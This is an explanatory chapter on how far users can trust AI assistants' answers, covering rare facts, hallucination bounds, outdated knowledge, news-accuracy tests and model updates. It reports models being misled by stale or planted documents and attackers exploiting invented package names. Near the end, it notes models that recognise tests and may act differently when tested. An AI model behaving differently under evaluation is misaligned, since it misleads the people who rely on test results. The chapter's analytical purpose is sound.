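Projecting human ideas of difficulty onto AI would do less harm if the tasks that are hard for people were now also hard for newer models. The best evidence that this has happened comes from software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds that AI success falls as that time increases. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses records of which models could solve such tasks to estimate how hard each one is for AI. A simple formula linking this difficulty to the logarithm of human working time accounted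 for 81 percent of the variation.

That relationship is strong, but it is weaker in the middle of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks and found that AI difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Knowing how long a task takes a person would therefore help Ruth predict that a week-long project is riskier than a one-line fix, but not help much with the small programs she usually asks for. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier studies that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video tasks and on a broad range of economically useful work.

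Outside software the results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between human and AI difficulty on most of the question sets it examined. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between how well people and models did on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for the older GPT-4.1, but among the smaller versions of these two models, the older one was closer to people. *HUME* therefore shows no clear sign that newer models' results are converging with people's.

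A model can also become much better than people and fail in different places than they do. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on puzzles that people solved more often. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. Conversely, in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looks at how well AI grades pupils' short answers, models could struggle with items that human graders scored consistently.

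Models also differ in where they fail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models questions that need some common sense, such as noticing that you have to bring the car to a car wash. The weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the others. If Ruth switches assistants, what she learned about the old one's weaknesses may not apply to the new one.

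These studies use different tasks and measure difficulty in different ways, so they can't establish a trend. But they suggest that the complete lack of correlation in ChatGPT 3.5's mathematics was an extreme case. How hard people find a task now seems to be a useful guide for some kinds of task and a poor one for others.

### Does experience correct the mistake?

Researchers call an AI's ability "jagged" when it does very well in general but fails on particular questions, including some that look much like ones it gets right. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why such failures can keep surprising people as models improve. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the things it knows, and the planks between them sag more where the gap is longer. If half the gaps are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average gap is 5 meters. But someone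 crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long gaps, so the gap beneath her averages 6.8 meters over the whole walk. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters, which makes the bridge safer everywhere, but she still spends 80 percent of the walk on the longer ones.

This mathematical model assumes that users' questions fall evenly along the bridge. People who mostly ask about famous subjects will meet fewer gaps. Gans also shows that users who can tell where the gaps are gain a great deal, but that learning this from experience can be slow when questions differ in many ways.

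*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) suggests that people are slow to learn how accurate an assistant is, even in simple conditions. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. They did ten questions of each kind, in varying order, and saw the correct answer every time. For every 10 points more accurate they thought the assistant was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within each task they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the standard rules of probability require.

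Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between these tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because the borrowing formula also carries part of a general record into a new subject. Participants also could not have known that the tasks were unrelated. Some of the carryover may reflect temperament, since an optimistic person will give high estimates on every task. Participants' slowness to revise their estimates within a task is harder to defend, because each answer was direct evidence about that task.

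Knowing more about AI may not be enough to solve the problem. In the same experiment, people who scored higher on AI literacy started with higher expectations, and adjusting for literacy barely changed the carryover. Researchers can make a similar mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's responses resemble people's, researchers may expect it to perform like people on related tasks too.

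More specific help looks more promising. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which prompting people to think more deliberately about an AI system helped them understand what knowledge it used. In the delegation experiment, most people found the best plan when they had feedback, a neutral presentation and clear labels for the two kinds of problem. Ruth can give herself some of this help by labeling her questions by kind, as she does in her record.

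### When projection is a reasonable guess

Human projection can be reasonable in Dreyfuss and Raux's model. Most users know little about how an assistant works or whether its training included questions like theirs, but they know a lot about what people find hard. In the model, users take human difficulty as a first guess and combine it with a rough impression of what is hard for the AI. The less reliable that impression is, the more weight the first guess should get. A newcomer may therefore be right to project a good deal, and should project less as she checks more answers.

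The alternative is to judge the assistant separately on each kind of question. This keeps human difficulty from misleading the user, but she then has to check answers of each kind, and a newcomer might miss out on a useful assistant in the meantime. Whether projection is worth the risk depends on how closely human and AI difficulty agree on the tasks in question.

They are more likely to agree when a task is hard for people and for the assistant for the same reason. A long program has many steps, and a person or an assistant can go wrong at any of them. So Ruth can reasonably expect a long program to be riskier than a short one, even before testing the assistant on either.

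Ruth's registration deadline is different, because an assistant can give it reliably only if it learned the right date in training or finds the right page. The question is easy for the county clerk, who works with the election calendar every day, and for Ruth if she calls the clerk, but that doesn't make it easy for the assistant. The programs it wrote for her were much harder for a person than reading a date off a calendar, but they aren't evidence that it has seen this calendar.

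## Facts that few sources mention

Far more documents contain the answer to Ruth's question about Constantinople than to her question about her county's deadline. When an assistant answers from training alone, this difference often affects its accuracy more than how hard a person would find the question.

### Why a single mention is often not enough

Thousands of training sentences put 1453 beside Constantinople. Each adjusts a model's parameters slightly in favour of that year, and the adjustments add up. Suppose that only one source, a local history, says that a clock tower in a small Anatolian town was built in 1891, and that this sentence appears once in the training data. It makes 1891 slightly more likely after the tower's name, but adjustments for millions of other sentences follow and can undo that change. The model may retain only what this tower has in common with others, such as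 the period in which the Ottomans built them. It can then produce a date from the right period, but 1889 and 1894 fit as well as 1891.

Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no rule that would let a model work them out. Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts arbitrary in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. For each true birthday, 364 false ones look just as plausible.

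### What one-time facts reveal about the error rate

Kalai and Vempala proved a result about base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not the later stages meant to remove falsehoods. Their result uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the method estimates about a 20 percent chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded. This is because if she has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all.

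The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20 percent of further statements from the same sources would give birthdays that are not in the training text. In ordinary text, a date nearly always follows "was born on", so a base model that imitates this text well will supply a date even for someone whose birthday was not in its training text, and that date will almost always be wrong.

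OpenAI extended the result in 2025 to cover questions, and training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training statements. *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces the answers it rates as likely with how often the training text contains them.

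With 100 million birthday statements, *s* at 20 percent, *w* at 364 and *δ* at zero, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the model must get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. OpenAI also proved that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20 percent, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the bound falls below 8 percent.

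A large enough model could memorize every birthday that appears only once in its training text, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model gets those birthdays wrong. The errors can all fall on birthdays missing from the text, and the number that appear once only indicates how many are missing. Real models have limited capacity, so they also fail to retain many facts that appear once.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one standard wording, and that users ask about things in the same proportions as the text covers them. OpenAI expects error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail, as they do in practice. The theorem also assumes that the answers follow no pattern. This assumption fits birthdays better than registration deadlines, which often fall a fixed number of days before an election.

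*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that its exact size varied with the model's type and capacity and with the data, so it treats the result as qualitative. Ruth couldn't calculate an error rate from the formula anyway, because she doesn't know what share of county deadlines appear once in her assistant's training text.

She can still use it to judge which facts are riskier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of published articles, because real titles usually appear in several catalogues and reference lists. When models invent titles anyway, the cause must be something else, such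 as limited capacity.

### What changes when a model can decline

OpenAI shows that invented facts aren't inevitable with the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program would never invent a birthday. The theorem that language models will invent some facts assumes they are well calibrated, and this program isn't, because it declines to answer far more often than people do in ordinary text. Later training can move an assistant in the same direction.

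Most tests reward models for guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters of those wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Ruth would be better off with GPT-5-mini, because she would go to the county office if it said "I don't know" but not if it gave her a wrong date.

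Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. A user can try something similar by asking for an answer only if the assistant is at least 90 percent sure. This isn't a reliable safeguard, because a question that asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only if the model knew it still produced three wrong dates.

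### Measurements on obscure things

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy falls as subjects become less well known in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*. They asked three models to write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, and measured fame by visits to English Wikipedia. The 81 rivers in the best-known group, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande, received a third of all visits to river pages. The most obscure group includes the Pequonnock River. A small language model split each answer into separate claims, usually 25 to 30, and checked them against Wikipedia.

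Wikipedia supported 74 percent of GPT-5's claims about the best-known rivers, but only 50 percent of its claims about the most obscure ones. The share fell from 77 to 63 percent for cars and from 88 to 63 percent for disasters. The two smaller models scored lower and also did worse on obscure subjects.

Part of this gap between the best-known and most obscure subjects may come from how the claims were checked. An obscure river usually has a short Wikipedia page, so a true claim about it can go unsupported. When the researchers gave the checker more Wikipedia pages, the gap shrank by almost half, to between 8 and 14 points. This was mostly because scores for well-known subjects fell, perhaps because the extra pages led the checker to make mistakes.

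A simpler test compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5 was again least accurate on the most obscure rivers, with an average error of 17 percent, but it did better on the middle group (4 percent) than on the best known (10 percent). Even the most obscure rivers have reasonably full Wikipedia pages, unlike many of the things Ruth asks about.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on particular facts rather than whole subjects. Li asked 201 models, without web search, 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Some questions asked for the name of a university, museum or bridge, and others for the year it was founded or opened. The table uses the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a thing as a rough measure of its fame.

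| Language editions | Number of questions | Correct on names | Correct on years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

The models knew the names of famous things much better than their years. With only 39 questions in the last row, the drop from 53 to 47 percent could be chance, but the 26-point gap between names and years is less likely to be. Li's explanation is that models need enough mentions of each fact, and every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name while only a few give its opening year. Li couldn't count mentions in the training text, so this remains a hypothesis, but other results fit it. The founding years of towns, which tend to appear only in the history section of a town's page, were much harder than the towns' fame would predict. The founding years of academic journals were easier than expected.

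Questions about years also often got wrong answers instead of refusals. Between 37 and 47 percent of the answers about years were wrong, compared with under 1 percent for capitals. Almost any four-digit number is plausible as a year, and readers can't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

Larger models know more of these facts. Among models whose size is public, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. But newer models knew little more than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 83 percent overall, yet even the leading models got only about a quarter of the most obscure questions right, partly by lucky guessing. A better assistant can answer more obscure questions than its predecessor, but some facts will still be too rare for it to know.

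### Evidence that seems to point the other way

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found that GPT-5.4's statements were slightly more accurate for less popular subjects. They asked models to list every fact they could about a subject as short statements, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that the pages supported, and recall, the share of the pages' facts that the model listed.

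GPT-5.4's precision rose from 62 percent on the most popular subjects to 69 percent on the least popular, while its recall fell from 47 to 34 percent. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell from 48 to 37 percent, and Llama 4 Scout's changed little. The researchers checked 500 statements for each level of popularity, so chance could easily produce a rise almost as large as GPT-5.4's seven points.

The instructions may explain much of the difference from Braslavski's results. They suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and as few as 5 or 10 for a less popular one, and told the model to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. A model can keep its precision high by listing only the few facts it has learned well. GPT-5.4 seems better at this than the other two. Given 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", it made statements about 22 of them, compared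 with 43 for DeepSeek and 91 for Llama.

Low precision also doesn't mean that the unsupported statements are false. In the main experiment, the pages contradicted under 5 percent of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 28 percent, many of which may be true.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that models make mistakes because they prefer famous names. The researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models had to choose between the two names without web access. All of them made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for fame would produce. GPT-5.2, at its higher reasoning setting, was wrong 8 percent of the time in those cases and 14 percent in the others.

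This is good evidence against a simple preference for fame, but it doesn't show that rare facts are as easy as common ones. Every model had a lower error rate on questions that included a scientist from the most famous 1 percent, as we would expect if models have learned more about famous people.

The study also shows that a model can state the relevant facts correctly and still fail to use them. Hu and colleagues asked two separate questions about the facts needed to choose between the scientists in each pair. GPT-5.2 answered both correctly for 87 percent of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 6 percent of those cases. When it missed at least one of the facts, it chose wrongly 37 percent of the time.

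### Which measurement fits the question

Ruth should choose the measurement that most resembles her request. If she asks for a general description of an obscure river, the assistant can decide which facts to include, so precision matters most. Precision may be fairly good if the assistant leaves out what it doesn't know.

Asking for the river's length is different because Ruth chooses the fact. GPT-5.4 listed only about a third of the available facts about the least popular subjects. It may have known others, but if she asks for one it never learned, it has to decline or guess. Li's questions are closer to this situation, and they show that she should consider how often people write down that particular fact rather than how famous the subject is.

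When an assistant answers a niche question from training alone, these results make 50 percent a more sensible starting estimate of its accuracy than the 90 percent that a good assistant might achieve on questions in general. The true rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and how rare the fact is. An assistant that often declines to answer may be more accurate when it does.

### What web search repairs

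With web search, an assistant can answer from a page that wasn't in its training data, so a single mention of a fact may be enough. The scientist study suggests how much search could help. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the question, error rates fell from 2.5–37 percent to 0–3.4 percent. But they supplied the right profiles themselves, so the study didn't test how well models find the right information.

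A rarely mentioned fact can be hard to find when several things share a name. Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, and a search for a lesser-known one may bring up pages about the famous one. Search also can't find a fact that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example, and the right reply there is still "I don't know".

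When few reliable pages cover a topic, one false page can determine the answer. As of September 2025, Wikipedia gave the length of the Chicago River as 156 miles, while Wikidata mistakenly gave it as 1.6 miles. An assistant that found only the Wikidata entry could copy it perfectly and still be wrong. Other pages would expose the error for a river this well known, but an obscure river may have no other pages to compare. Li found that for questions about very obscure things, 33 to 46 percent of one varied group of candidate facts from Wikidata failed a separate check against the web.

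If one page in twenty on some topic gives a wrong date, an assistant that relies on one page will be wrong 5 percent of the time. If it goes with the majority of five pages whose writers made their mistakes independently, it will be wrong less than 0.2 percent of the time. But if four of the pages copied their date from the fifth, the error rate is 5 percent again, even though all five agree.

Deliberate deception is also easier when few pages mention a fact. A single invented page might be enough to make assistants give a false year for the clock tower, whereas a false year for the fall of Constantinople would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. Ruth may not discover the error by opening the assistant's link, because she would only confirm that it had copied the page correctly. If she searched herself, she would probably find the same page. She would need a source with independent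 evidence, such as the town's archive.

Having few pages about a fact does less harm when one of them is authoritative. Ruth's deadline may appear on only a few pages, but if one belongs to the office that runs the election, she doesn't need four more with the same date. The assistant could still miss that page and rely on another, and only tests on real counties can show how often that happens.

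### How to recognize a niche fact

Ruth can't see how often a fact appears in the training text, but she can make a reasonable guess by asking herself a few questions:

- Who would have had a reason to write this down? Thousands of authors have had a reason to give the year Constantinople fell. Few people besides election officials and local reporters have a reason to publish her county's deadline.
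- Would someone writing about the subject mention this fact in passing? Writers who mention a bridge nearly always name it, but they seldom say when it opened.
- Could a well-informed person work the answer out? Anyone who has cooked other dried beans can estimate how long chickpeas take, but knowing the dates of other clock towers gives only a rough idea of when this one went up.
- Would a slightly different answer look just as believable? Exact dates, prices, measurements and the names of little-known people usually fail this test.
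- Does the subject share its name with something better known? If it does, the assistant may give a correct fact about the wrong thing.
- How many pages turn up in a search, and where did each get its information? Ten pages that repeat one press release amount to a single source.

The answer to any one of these questions isn't enough to tell whether a fact is niche, because a rare fact can still be easy to work out and a famous subject can have obscure details. The registration deadline looks niche by most of these questions, and it would even if Ruth lived in one of the country's best-known counties.

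## Facts that change, and assistants that change

Ruth's record covers one assistant's past answers about the world as it was then. Her county may have set a new registration deadline since the last election, and the company behind the assistant may have replaced the model that got her recipes right. Either change can make even an honestly scored record a poor guide to the assistant's current accuracy.

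### How an answer becomes outdated

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates outdated answers from invented ones by comparing models' answers with dated lists of who held various posts. An answer is outdated if it names a former office-holder and invented if it names someone who never held the post. Outdated answers are harder to catch because real sources support them. If the assistant gives Ruth the deadline for the previous election, she might find the same date in a newspaper and on an old county leaflet.

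An answer from training alone will be outdated if the fact changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. It can also be outdated if the fact changed a few months before the cutoff, because the training data includes years of pages with the old answer and only a few with the new one. A web search can correct both problems, but the assistant may not run one, or it may fetch an old page.

### How quickly answers expire

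Suppose that a share *h* of facts of some kind changes each year. If the assistant's information is *t* years old, the chance that it is still true is

(1 − *h*)^*t*

The table compares facts that rarely change, such as a public library's street address, with facts that often change, such as the price of a subscription. The values of *h* are illustrations, not measurements.

| Age of the information | Slow fact (*h* = 2%) | Fast fact (*h* = 60%) |
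|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99% | 63% |
| 1 year | 98% | 40% |
| 2 years | 96% | 16% |
| 5 years | 90% | 1% |

The age counts from when the information was last known to be true, which may be long before the model's release. The formula also assumes that the assistant learned the fact correctly. If it learned 95 percent of facts correctly, then after six months it would get 94 percent of slow facts and 60 percent of fast ones right. Someone who had checked only library addresses would badly overestimate its accuracy on prices.

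Ruth can't look up *h* for each question, but she can usually guess roughly how long an answer lasts. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never. A language model assigned the classes, which matched human judgments for 76 percent of a sample of 240 questions. For 1,121 of the questions, the expected rate of change depended on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them.

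A constant *h* is a poor fit for facts like these and for Ruth's deadline. The date may stay the same for months and then change when the next election comes up. For such a fact, she should ask whether there has been an occasion for it to change since the page was written, which matters more than the page's age.

### Knowing the new answer and giving the old one

A single event can change thousands of facts at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new map without web search. At least 20 of them could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reorganization. But when a question about an old address didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Most of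 their other answers gave the old province, and some gave both.

Most of these models did much better when the question included "as of" and a recent month, and six of the 20 then answered every question correctly. Putting today's date in a company's background instructions to its model helped less. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68 percent of the time.

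Some of the old answers are defensible, since a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. But when the researchers used ward names that exist on both maps, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never gave the old province alone, while a DeepSeek model still did so 82 percent of the time. Ruth can easily add the month and the name of the election to her question. This is only a partial fix, because the date also led two models to give a new province for some places that the reform had left in their old one.

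Search brings a different risk, because an outdated document can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had reversed. They gave models a genuine but outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without it. Adding one such document per question overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's right answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's, even with no instruction to follow the document. In a stress test on the much stronger GPT-5.5, it overturned 74 of 83 right answers about medicine.

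Telling the models the dates of the document and the question made little difference. But when they were told when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47. So if Ruth opens the link behind an answer, she should check which election the deadline is for, as well as the date at the top of the page.

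These models were given only one document, whereas a search usually returns several. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, seven small models that lacked information about the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent for five models that had it. Those five were also larger or came from other companies, so having the information may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the results suggest that an old page does the most harm when the search doesn't also return the new one.

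### Tests on the news

News questions test how assistants handle recent changes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran such a test with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent. The larger figure includes missing or unsuitable sources, so the smaller one is more relevant if Ruth wants to know whether a date is right.

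Outdated information was one of the most common errors. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his successor was elected, and one of them gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

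The broadcasters have a stake in these results. Assistants compete with them for readers, and the report calls for more control over how assistants use their work and for action by regulators. That could influence how severely a journalist judges missing context, but it would hardly affect their judgment on a factual question such as whether Francis was still pope.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, reported a larger test in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, health, the economy and other subjects. About 30 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error. The share was nearly 36 percent for questions about elections, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

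An answer with an error may still be mostly right. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being true, about a third of such answers will contain at least one mistake. Forum AI's figure is therefore compatible with a much lower error rate for a single date, but someone who relies on the whole answer still faces the higher rate.

Forum AI also has an interest in the outcome, since it promotes its own grading technology and argues that AI companies need outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta and hopes the results will push companies to prioritize news more. AI judges graded the answers and agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. The 14 percent disagreement rate is higher than the 9 percent error rate Forum AI reports for ChatGPT, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Anthropic, whose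 Claude had errors in 41 percent of its answers, asked to see the underlying data.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better impression of assistants. The team was mostly from Stanford University, with two members affiliated with the AI company Together AI. Over two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories and put each question to six chatbots on the day it was written. Four of the six scored above 90 percent, and the best reached 95.6 percent. On an earlier test of current news, the best systems scored about 60 percent in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The tests differ, but assistants have plainly become much better at answering questions about the day's events.

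The researchers also found conditions that lower these scores. When they removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent. When they slipped a small false detail into questions about American and Canadian news, four chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent fell to between 19 and 70 percent. In the main test, over 70 percent of errors occurred because the chatbot found no useful source or found one that gave different details. BBC stories are also prominent on the web, although the BBC blocks some AI companies from collecting its pages.

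The two 2026 tests rank the products in nearly opposite orders. Forum AI found ChatGPT the most accurate and Grok the least. In the February test, Grok 4 scored 95 percent and GPT-5, the main OpenAI model tested, scored 85. The tests used different questions, answer formats and, in at least some cases, model versions, so Ruth can't learn from either one which assistant is best for news in general.

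### The assistant changes too

People who say "ChatGPT" was right last year are using one name for a series of different systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Other researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, though the model name had stayed the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that companies often make such changes without telling users.

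A newer version can be worse at a particular job. In essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a standard measure of agreement between graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test, found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed some data-processing tasks. It also describes a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The study suggests that an unannounced change may be the cause, but models can also give different answers to the same request by chance.

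An update can leave an assistant's average success rate unchanged and still hurt some users. If it fixes 5 answers in 100 and breaks 5 others, a user who relied on the five it broke is worse off, and she can't easily tell in advance which answers will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that none of the several warning signs tested worked in every setting.

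An update can also change what an assistant does when it lacks good information. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, as they adopted web search, according to NewsGuard findings cited by EBU. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent over the same period. Among only the questions they answered, the share rose from 26 to 35 percent. A user who had learned in 2024 that her assistant declined to answer when it lacked good information would have trusted it too much in 2025.

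Even on a single day, one product name can cover several systems:

- **Search.** On American and Canadian news, Suzgun and colleagues found that switching search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.
- **Reasoning.** When Phan and Nguyen included a date in the question, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province 20 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 94 percent with it. Reasoning doesn't always help. Without a date, it lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 51 to 9 percent, mostly because the model began naming both provinces with the old one first.
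- **Model size and price.** A free plan may offer a smaller model than a paid one. In the February news test, GPT-4o mini scored 16 points below GPT-5. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent in the second, but it had used mostly paid versions the first time and free ones the second. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of newer models.
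- **Automatic switching.** Some assistants choose a faster or slower model for each question, or move a user to a smaller one when she reaches a limit. Ruth's recipes and her deadline may go to different models although she changed no setting.
- **Stored memory.** An assistant that keeps notes about its user may answer differently for Ruth than for her neighbor. If she has moved and the notes still give her old county, the assistant may look up the wrong deadline. The error would act much like a false detail in her question, except that she wouldn't see it.

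### Where newer models have not improved

Assistants got much better at same-day news between 2022 and 2026, but progress in one subject doesn't guarantee progress in another. Programs often rely on packages, which are ready-made software that programmers install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of those names and upload harmful code, which the next person who follows the advice will install.

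Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2024 study of this problem with the same programming requests and five newer models. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages each model mentioned didn't exist, so none did better than the best 2024 model, which had a rate of 3.6 percent. The improvement was among openly available models, which averaged 21.7 percent in 2024. The only one in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 percent.

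Churilov first published the study in May 2026 with rates of 4.6 to 6.1 percent, then lowered them in November after checking every name against the live registries and finding that some names counted as errors were correct. The models in the study had no access to a registry, and an assistant that looks up each package before recommending it could avoid most of these errors. The ability to look things up may also explain why news answers improved so much more, since the chatbots in the news test could search for what they didn't know. Some of DeepSeek's replies in Churilov's study also carried the label of a different model, so the company may have switched models without notice during or shortly after the test.

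Ruth will usually notice an invented package, because the installation fails. But about 1 percent of the invented names became real packages within six months, and at least one of those contained malware. If she installed such a package, her program might run, and she would count the answer as a success.

### Tested and ordinary behavior

Published scores come from tests, and tests differ from ordinary use. The questions in the February news test began by stating the day's date. Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that this alone can prevent some outdated answers, but few people include the date in their questions. Test questions can also leak into later training data, which makes models look better than they are. The answer key can go out of date too, as *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) points out, and then a correct answer is marked wrong.

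There is also evidence that some models can often recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score may not carry over to ordinary use. This is a greater concern for conduct than for knowledge, because recognizing a test can't give a model a deadline it never learned, but it could affect whether the model searches, double-checks or admits that it doesn't know. A published score doesn't show how large the difference is for a particular assistant.

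Ruth's own checks largely avoid this problem. She asks her questions because she wants the answers, and she doesn't tell the assistant that she rolls a die to decide which ones to look up. Her small record therefore describes the assistant's ordinary behavior, which a much larger published test may not.

### When to restart a record

After an update, old and new answers may no longer be exchangeable, but the old ones are rarely worthless. Ruth can treat her earlier record like one from a neighboring subject and count it as *m* extra answers. Suppose the old version got 46 of 50 checked answers right, or 92 percent, and the new one gets 7 of its first 10. If she sets *m* at 10, her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right is (9.2 + 7)/20, or 81 percent. She would get 88 percent if she gave the old record full weight and 70 percent if she ignored it.

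*RADE* (2026) advises companies to test each update on a fixed set of questions and a fresh set, and she can do the same to choose *m*. She might keep 20 old questions whose answers she has confirmed and ask them again after an update. The set should include some that the assistant got wrong, because questions it got right can only show decline. For time-sensitive questions, she also has to look up the correct answer again.

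She shouldn't read much into one changed answer. In the 2023 comparison of GPT versions, a single version's answer changed up to 7 percent of the time when researchers repeated a question. At that rate, a set of 20 questions would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one changed answer without any update, but only about a 1 percent chance of five or more. Five changes would be a good reason to make *m* small. The fresh questions are there to catch weaknesses that the fixed set misses.

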